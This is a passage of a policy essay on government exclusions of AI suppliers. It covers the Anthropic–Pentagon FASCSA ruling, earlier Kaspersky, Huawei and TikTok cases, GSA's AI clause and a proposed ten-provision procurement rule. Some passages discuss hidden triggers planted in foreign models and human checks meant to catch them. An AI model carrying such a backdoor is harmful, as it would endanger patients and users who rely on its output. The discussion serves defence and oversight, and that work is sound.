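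The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also noted times when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

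The majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of using less intrusive measures, to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. Rozenshtein had listed several ordinary tools short of a designation. The Pentagon could have ended its contracts, declined to renew them or told particular contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. It could also have started debarment, the standard process for banning a contractor, which includes notice, a chance to respond and a decision-maker insulated from political pressure. Almost any narrower measure takes more work than a total ban, so if extra work is enough to rule out an alternative, the duty to consider alternatives restrains officials very little.

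The majority treated the missing notice as harmless, reasoning that an earlier chance to reply would not have helped because Anthropic had since made its arguments and failed. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. But a reply before the decision might have corrected the mistake about remote access before Hegseth publicly committed himself. Katsas and Rao also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

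Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and not a contractor's honest and open enforcement of limits on how its product may be used. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

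The majority had reasonable textual grounds. Congress had used "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in FASCSA, and courts normally assume that a change in wording signals a change in meaning. "Extract data" can also describe ordinary commercial behaviour, not just espionage. But a dictionary meaning of "manipulate" that covers all skilful control would include everything a software company does to its own product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own description of the threats it had in mind supports a different reading.

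On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

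### What the broad reading means for other suppliers

Under the majority's reading, a company can meet the definition of a supply-chain risk without being foreign, dishonest or careless. Suppose a Dutch firm sells software that finds vehicles in satellite pictures, under a licence that forbids its use in choosing targets. The firm would meet the definition because it controls how the product works and declines to allow one use, and so would an American firm with the same licence.

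Nearly every AI developer also meets the definition, since almost all commercial models refuse some requests. DeepSeek's model, which refused to write code for Falun Gong in CrowdStrike's tests, would qualify, but so would an American model that refused to help with a nerve agent. At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that Claude remained unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns are reasonable, but they apply to every large language model, so officials cannot use a definition based on them to decide which models to exclude.

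The remaining limits are the Secretary's written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and the court's review of that finding. A court that defers to the Pentagon on security and accepts convenience as a reason to skip narrower measures will seldom overturn the finding. Then a supplier's best protection is to agree to whatever the customer asks. A large company can sometimes refuse, but a small one that depends on military contracts usually can't.

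Court review can be too slow to protect a small company. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, and contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a conflict. The court sped up the schedule, but 200 days still passed between Anthropic's petition and the ruling. A start-up with six months of cash that earned most of its revenue from defence contractors would have closed before it learned whether the exclusion was lawful.

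Anthropic's dispute was with a customer, and no evidence suggests that a competitor started it. Competitors still benefited, as OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, and several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Judged by the four signs of capture, the case looks unlike the drone dispute, because nothing indicates that the companies that benefited had lobbied for the designation or supplied the evidence for it.

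Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is still relevant to a provenance rule. An official who can use an exclusion power to win an argument about contract terms could also use it to favour one supplier over another, and the D.C. Circuit would apply the same lenient review. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors, but objected to using a law against sabotage for that purpose when the ordinary rules for ending a contract were available.

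### Earlier challenges

Other companies have challenged exclusions on both sides of the Atlantic:

| Case | Power used | Evidence shown | Notice given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, United States (2018) | DHS directive, then an act of Congress | Russian law and the software's deep access to computers | A chance to reply to DHS after the directive | Kaspersky lost |
| Huawei, United States (2020 and 2021) | Section 889 and the FCC's subsidy rule | Public findings about Chinese law and Huawei's ties to the state | Public comment on the FCC rule | Huawei lost both cases |
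| Xiaomi, United States (2021) | Pentagon list that barred American investment | Its work on 5G and AI, and an award to its founder | None | Xiaomi won an injunction, and the Pentagon dropped the listing |
| TikTok, United States (2025) | Act of Congress | Data collection and China's legal powers | 270 days to find a buyer | TikTok lost in a unanimous Supreme Court |
| Kaspersky, Germany (2022) | Public warning by the cybersecurity agency | The software's access, Russian law and the war in Ukraine | Short notice before publication | Kaspersky lost |
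| Huawei, Sweden (2021 and 2022) | Conditions on 5G licences | Assessments by the security service and the armed forces | Regulator addressed the conditions to phone companies | Huawei lost, then lost its appeal |
| Elisa, Estonia | Refusal to authorise Huawei equipment | Officials' assessment of the manufacturer as high-risk | Decision on Elisa's own application | Tallinn court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2024 |

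Companies have had the least success challenging laws that name them. Kaspersky argued that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit held that keeping a supplier off government computers is prevention, not punishment, and a Texas judge rejected Huawei's challenge on much the same grounds. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court accepted that the government could act to keep China from getting data about some 170 million American users. The Court based its decision on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

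Exclusions that officials imposed alone and on little evidence have held up less well in court. The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi relied mainly on the company's investment in 5G and AI, which is common among consumer electronics firms, and on an award for entrepreneurs that the Chinese state had given its founder. The judge found this far too little to show ties to the Chinese military, and Xiaomi was off the list within about four months. Lin's judgment fits this pattern, since the Pentagon's whole rationale was Michael's memo.

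A company can win on procedure and still be excluded. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on a complaint by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's judgment, the court held that the government should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before listing it. But the judges left the listing in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon. Five weeks later the same court accepted that urgency could excuse the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic first.

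European judges have mostly deferred as well. German courts held that the agency did not need proof of wrongdoing by Kaspersky, because its software had extensive access to computers and Russia could pressure the company. Elisa's case raises a new issue because the challenger is a phone operator that wants to use the equipment, not the suspected manufacturer. The Tallinn court's questions include how far EU law limits a member state's security decisions and whether an operator forced to give up equipment can claim compensation. An AI company that had built its product on a barred model would be in a similar position to Elisa.

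These cases suggest that an American statute barring models from named countries, such as the No Adversarial AI Act, would probably survive a developer's challenge, at least for government purchases. Courts would examine an official's decision to list a particular company more closely. They would seldom ask whether Congress had chosen a sensible country or scope, so lawmakers can't expect judges to correct a poorly targeted rule.

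An excluded company's government can also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), though with little prospect of relief. WTO agreements let a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each country judges this for itself. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held instead that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it. Under that test, a government could more easily defend a ban on Chinese models in weapons systems than in restaurant software. But when panels rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs in 2022, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December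 2019. The rulings therefore never became binding, and a Chinese complaint about a model ban could end the same way.

### Exclusions that officials hold back

Courts can review what officials do, but they have almost no control over a decision not to act. For example, the administration has delayed adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that an interagency committee had approved the companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, and that its approval normally leads to a listing. A listing would have required American suppliers to get a licence, which is hard to obtain, before selling to DeepSeek, but would not by itself have stopped Americans from using its models.

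No one could easily have challenged the delay. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress has also exempted export controls from most judicial review, so a listed company has limited grounds for a challenge. If the committee was right about the danger, American companies went on supplying firms that posed a security risk. Any firm it had wrongly judged dangerous had no published finding to answer, although the leaked approval could still damage its business.

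The contrast with the DeepSeek order is awkward for the government, because DHS issued that order while the broader trade listing still waited on diplomacy. The administration published no reasons for treating the measures differently. It may have had good ones, since a procurement ban provokes Beijing less than a trade blacklist, but an outsider can't tell whether security, trade talks or a company's lobbying decided which measure went ahead.

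TikTok's case went much the same way after the government won in court. The law took effect in January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement that year while his administration sought a deal on the app's American business. Companies that expect such bargaining have a reason to lobby for delay as well as exclusion, and their arguments may never appear in a court record because there is no formal decision to review.

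## A rule drafted to be proportionate and hard to capture

In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a provenance rule, then rewrote it twice after hearing from industry. Other federal agencies buy through contracts the GSA negotiates, so its terms affect much of the government's spending on AI.

### How GSA rewrote its AI clause

GSA released the first draft on 6 March. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contractors would have to "use only American AI Systems" and could not use AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), the agency issued the draft through a routine update of its standing contracts, not formal rulemaking, and gave suppliers very little time to comment.

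The draft defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". An official applying that definition to Composer 2 would have had to decide whether Cursor's training counted for more than Moonshot's. The draft's ban on foreign components would have excluded Composer 2 anyway. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the ban covered foreign open-source parts of a model, and nearly every AI product contains some code written by foreigners. Few suppliers could have complied fully, so officials would have had to choose which breaches to ignore.

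In June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" models that met three criteria, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out:

- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to its law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of the government's data, and nobody under an adversary government's influence developed or operates the core model.
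- Foreign-made parts, such as open-source components, are incidental and introduce no security risk or foreign control.

A contractor that used an American model for 60% of its work and Qwen for the rest could not have known whether it had "maximized" anything. The last criterion was impossible to meet as written. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller software companies, told GSA that all software carries some security risk and that contractors cannot investigate every volunteer behind an open-source component. It cited a price of $420 for a Secret-level government background investigation, so checking 300 contributors would cost $126,000. A company that trained its own closed model would have far fewer outsiders to check.

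The June draft also exempted models embedded in a "common commercial product". The association warned that this could exempt ChatGPT but not a small firm's medical or financial model. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade body, welcomed the risk-based approach to foreign ownership but thought the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

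GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition rules that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several changes that followed the comments. The clause now expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, and among subcontractors, only those that handle government data take on its duties. Nvidia had asked for that principle, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

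The developer's country still matters. Contractors need not pass the requirements on origin and foreign control down to open-source components or to "fully open" models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a fully open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, code and training data. Models with only public weights, such as Qwen and Kimi, don't get this exception, even when they run on a computer with no network connection.

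The March ban would have helped the American developers of closed models most, because it removed foreign competitors and made open models risky to use. GSA was also buying from two of these developers. It reached a 27-month discount deal with OpenAI in September (Jamison 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). In October it expanded a deal that gives agencies 40% off the usage price of Anthropic's models (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Neither deal shows that OpenAI or Anthropic shaped the clause, and the final text favours them less than the first draft did.

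Disclosure of base models remains a weak point. The June draft made contractors name every developer involved, and its definition of a developer might have included Moonshot, which made the model underlying Composer 2. GSA removed that definition from the final text. A contractor that has to say which model it uses could now answer "Composer 2" without disclosing the base model.

### Ten provisions

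The draft rule below borrows from GSA's clause, the comments on it and other published proposals. It would bind federal agencies, contractors that handle agency data, and operators of essential services such as hospitals and power grids. In the draft, an exclusion is a ban on a model for some or all uses.

> 1. An official who restricts a model must name the harm: foreign access to data, harmful behaviour in the model, or dependence on its supplier. The restriction may cover only products that can cause that harm.

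The DHS order against DeepSeek would have failed this provision, because its reasons hardly applied to the self-hosted models it also covered. Requiring precision has drawbacks, since a specific reason may reveal what intelligence agencies know and a narrow order leaves gaps for a supplier to use. Supporters of excluding models by country would add that China could switch from reading data to planting faults once officials had guarded against data access. But officials can name both harms if they have grounds for both, and they can publish the kind of harm while keeping the evidence classified.

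> 2. Duties depend on how much damage a failure could do in that use, as set out in this table.

| Tier | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low: public data, and a person checks the result | Drafting restaurant descriptions | A list of base models |
| Middle: personal or confidential data | A support desk that reads customers' accounts | Also data controls, security tests and logs |
| High: a failure could endanger life or stop an essential service | Controlling a power grid | Also an independent check before each action |

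Without tiers, the seller of a menu-writing tool carries the same burden as the seller of software for a power station, and a large company can bear it more easily than a small one. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, proposed sorting uses into incidental, supporting and core, and applying GSA's clause only to core uses. But a note-taking tool may be incidental to a contract and still hold patients' records. The Association for Competitive Technology would base the tiers on the amount and type of data. That would cover the note-taking tool but not a model that controls machinery.

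Suppliers and officials will argue about the borders between tiers, and uses change. The association gives the example of a supplier that adds a language model to an existing product and later makes the model central to it. The agency would then have to reclassify the product. Security officials may also fear that staff will paste secrets into a low-tier tool. This is a fair worry about any tool that accepts text, so agencies should keep low-tier tools off the systems that hold sensitive records.

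> 3. A seller must name every model whose weights it trained further or merged to make its product, however much it changed them, and every earlier ancestor it knows of. It may write "unknown" if that is true. Ancestry alone does not bar a product.

The threshold is a yes-or-no question, so a seller cannot avoid it through extra training, as it could with a percentage. Friedman and Leiserson proposed the separate field for ancestry, and the distinction between what a seller does not know and what it withholds comes from the 2026 rules on software ingredient lists. Sellers would lose a trade secret, since competitors would learn which free model is good enough for the product. Naming the base model lets an agency trace a fault in it to the products built on it, so the name is useful even if the product stays on sale, which supporters of a country ban may doubt. A ban would need the same record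 of which products use which models.

> 4. When a model runs where its developer has no access, officials must judge it separately from the developer's own service. Research on isolated computers needs only a record of the model.

GSA's exception depends on whether the developer published its training data, which doesn't affect whether a user's data can leak. Where the model runs is a better guide to that risk. A dishonest reseller could claim to host a model itself while forwarding requests to China, so the operator would have to block or log outgoing connections. Researchers need the lighter rule because CAISI and others find faults in Chinese models by running them. Hidden behaviour does work offline, as supporters of exclusion point out, so this provision removes only the data-transfer duties and keeps the tests.

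> 5. Before excluding a model, an official must consider keeping its data in the country, limiting what it can do, and testing or repairing it, and must explain in writing why each would fail. Extra work for the agency is not a sufficient reason.

FASCSA has a similar duty, but the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon skip it in Anthropic's case to avoid delay and expense. The draft's second sentence is meant to prevent that. Britain explained each of its limits on Huawei, so the task is feasible. But it takes time, and the main attraction of a country ban is speed. The draft therefore allows a 90-day emergency exclusion while officials write their reasons. One order could also cover a developer's future models if they all pose the same harm, as every model on DeepSeek's own servers does.

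> 6. Every model in a tier takes the same tests with the same pass mark, whoever made it. The developer's country may count against a model only where tests and other safeguards cannot deal with the harm.

An essay in Just Security proposed equal tests as the condition for market access. Federal purchasing text that the Department of Energy (2025) circulated also treats a supplier's home country as one piece of evidence, listing foreign control and that country's laws among several risk factors, along with the setting in which the agency uses the product.

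A public laboratory would have to pay for much of the testing, and agencies might lose an American model they liked. GSA reserves the right to run its own automated tests. In its comments on the June draft, the Association for Competitive Technology asked for a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign the contract. If the agency published what it tests and the pass mark but kept the questions secret, small firms could prepare and no one could train a model on the answers.

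Supporters of exclusion will say that equal tests don't account for Beijing's motive to plant a secret trigger. The rule's second sentence takes that motive into account in the few high-tier uses where a model acts too fast for anyone to check it.

> 7. Officials must accept a verified record from any developer, in any open format. They may not demand a particular company's tool or certificate.

Under the June draft, a contractor could show compliance by getting signed statements from its suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the major model providers don't sign such statements for individual customers, and proposed accepting their published security certificates instead. The certificates are useful evidence of how a company protects its systems, but they don't list base models. The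 Coalition also suggested that GSA draw up a list of approved frontier companies. This would save contractors a lot of work but shut out any start-up that GSA had not yet approved.

The provision covers only what an outsider has verified, such as a file's hash or a training run that an independent cloud service recorded. It excludes other claims because it is sensible to treat any company's statement as worthless if nobody can check it. Supporters of a country ban would say the same of any statement from a company that Beijing can command. Independent checks cost money, and a careless checker could approve a false record.

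> 8. Anyone who gives officials evidence, test results or draft wording must state which competing products they sell or fund. The agency publishes the submission and the declared interest with its decision, and publishes every exemption with the reason for it.

GSA's public comment file lets anyone compare Nvidia's request with the final clause, knowing that Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run. By contrast, the House committees have not named the frontier developers that advised their inquiry. Disclosure matters as much for exemptions as for exclusions. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers are not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company on the basis of its place on the Pentagon's list. Companies that use Alibaba's Qwen models or compete with them have an interest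 in knowing why.

The rule might discourage a company from reporting a real flaw in a rival's model, and publishing a report too early could help hackers or show the Chinese government what Americans had discovered. The agency could withhold technical details until the developer fixed the flaw, and could classify its sources, but it would always publish the submitter's name and commercial interest.

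> 9. Before an exclusion takes effect, the agency gives its unclassified reasons to the developer and to the sellers it knows have built on the model, and allows them 30 days to reply. In an emergency it may impose the exclusion before doing so, but the exclusion lapses after 90 days unless the agency has answered the replies in writing.

This provision extends FASCSA's 30-day right of reply to contractors that have built on the excluded model. GSA's June draft required written notice of a fault before the agency could end a contract for bias and charge the contractor for removing the model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement. The draft set no minimum time for repairs, and the Coalition asked for 30 or 60 days. A warned supplier could use the 30 days to copy data or destroy evidence, so the emergency route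 exists for such cases. An early reply can catch a mistake, as it might have in Anthropic's case, though supporters may object that officials will spend their time answering companies.

> 10. An exclusion ends after two years unless the agency renews it on current evidence, after public comment.

An exclusion should expire after two years unless the agency renews it, because models change so quickly that test results from 2026 will be a poor guide to those on sale in 2028. Expiry also prevents a rival from gaining a permanent advantage, since it has to argue for renewal in public. A busy agency might let a sound exclusion lapse by accident, so it should have to start its review six months before the expiry date. Supporters of a permanent ban will say that China's intelligence law has no expiry date and that companies can plan better if the ban is permanent. If the law is unchanged and there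 is still no narrower measure, the agency can renew quickly by showing that. Two years would be too short for phone masts, but most companies can replace a model within months.

### An official's app and a hospital's offline model

Suppose a trade official pastes a confidential memo into DeepSeek's app on a government phone. Suppose also that a private hospital uses an assistant that an American company fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The assistant runs on a computer with no network connection and rewrites discharge notes in plain language.

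| Step | The official's app | The hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Foreign access to confidential drafts | A wrong drug dose, from an ordinary fault or a hidden trigger |
| Tier | Middle | High, because a wrong dose could endanger life |
| Where it runs | DeepSeek's servers in China | The hospital's own computer |
| Ancestry | DeepSeek's own model | Qwen3-32B, which the seller names |
| Tests | Unnecessary, since it fails on data | No wrong dose in 3,000 old notes |
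| Narrower measure | The same weights on an American host | A nurse checks each dose |
| Result | Agency bars the app from official devices and data | Hospital may use it with the nurse's check |

The agency could block the app the same day under the emergency route and then consider DeepSeek's reply. A promise to store the data in America would not be enough if staff in China could still read it. The rule would also cover Moonshot's app, or an American app that stored its conversations in Shanghai, neither of which the DHS order covers. It would not stop the official from using DeepSeek at home for personal tasks.

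The hospital's test found no errors in 3,000 notes, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 200 notes a day, that rate would produce a wrong dose every five days, so the nurse's check has to stay. If the nurse missed one error in 20, a wrong dose would reach a patient about every 100 days at worst. The same figures would apply to an American model with the same result. An American model that got two doses wrong in the 3,000 notes would fail a pass mark of 1 in 1,000, because its true rate could be as high as 2.1 in 1,000.

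The nurse could also catch a dose changed by a hidden trigger. If the hospital wanted to send the notes to patients unchecked, it would be giving up the only safeguard that doesn't depend on the tests, and officials could then count Alibaba's exposure to Beijing against the model.

### A start-up accused of hiding its base model

Suppose Larkfield, an invented start-up with 12 employees, sells an assistant that reviews contracts for a federal agency. Its record says that it fine-tuned Meta's Llama. A larger competitor tells the agency that the product really comes from DeepSeek. The agency would proceed as follows:

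1. The competitor states that it bid for the same contract and hands over all its comparisons. It had compared Larkfield's answers with 20 Chinese models and found one match, with the smaller R1 that DeepSeek built on Llama. With that many comparisons, a single false match would be no surprise.
2. The agency opens an inquiry without announcing it, because the match contradicts Larkfield's record. Larkfield goes on selling.
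3. Larkfield has 30 days to reply, and sends its download log and training records.
4. A neutral laboratory, at the agency's expense, compares the weights on Larkfield's own computers. They are closer to Llama than to R1.
5. The agency closes the case. It publishes the complaint and the competitor's interest, leaving out Larkfield's name unless Larkfield wants it included.

The result would differ if the weights were closer to R1. Larkfield would have to correct its record, and the agency would run the tests for the middle tier. If the assistant passed and the data stayed on American servers, the agency could keep it under this rule. Larkfield would face a penalty only if it had known its record was false, in which case it would have lost more by hiding the base model than by naming it.

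Federal law already punishes knowingly false statements to an agency, including the competitor's. But no procurement rule would stop the competitor from taking its story to journalists or to Larkfield's other customers. The best protection is a quick result, so the agency should set a deadline for the laboratory.

### Contract terms and new laws

GSA put its clause into effect without an act of Congress, so agencies could adopt much of this draft the same way. Private buyers could write similar terms into their contracts.

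| Provision | By contract now | What needs new law |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Yes, in the call for bids | A duty on all exclusion orders |
| Tiers | Yes | Duties on private operators of essential services |
| List of base models | Yes | A duty on sellers outside government contracts |
| Self-hosting and research | Yes, where no ban applies | Changes to bans that Congress has passed |
| Least restrictive measure | Only as the buyer's own policy | A limit that courts can enforce |
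| Same tests | Yes | Money for a public laboratory |
| Verified records | Yes | None for government purchases |
| Rivals' submissions | For bidders and contractors | Disclosure of the positions lobbyists take |
| Notice and reply | Yes, as time to correct a fault | Rights under FASCSA for sellers that built on the model |
| Expiry | Yes, with the contract | An end date for exclusion orders and statutory bans |

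A contract cannot lift an existing exclusion. While the DHS order stands, a federal civilian agency would need an exception to buy an assistant built on DeepSeek's weights, however well the assistant did in tests. DHS could narrow its order itself, but only Congress can change the ban in the defence authorisation act.

The hospital could start with two sentences in its next contract:

> The seller names every model whose weights it trained further or merged to make this product, and gives 30 days' notice before changing any of them. If the buyer questions the list, the seller has 30 days to correct or support it.

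The 30 days' notice comes from GSA's June draft. It suits a seller that delivers a fixed copy of the weights, but a company that resells somebody else's hosted model may not hear of a change in time. The Coalition raised this with GSA and asked it to make contractors report only what they know or could reasonably find out. Buyers also need bargaining power, since the major providers offer standard terms and rarely negotiate. An agency the size of GSA can insist on its own wording, but a single hospital probably can't unless it buys jointly with others or its seller already accepts the same terms for federal work.
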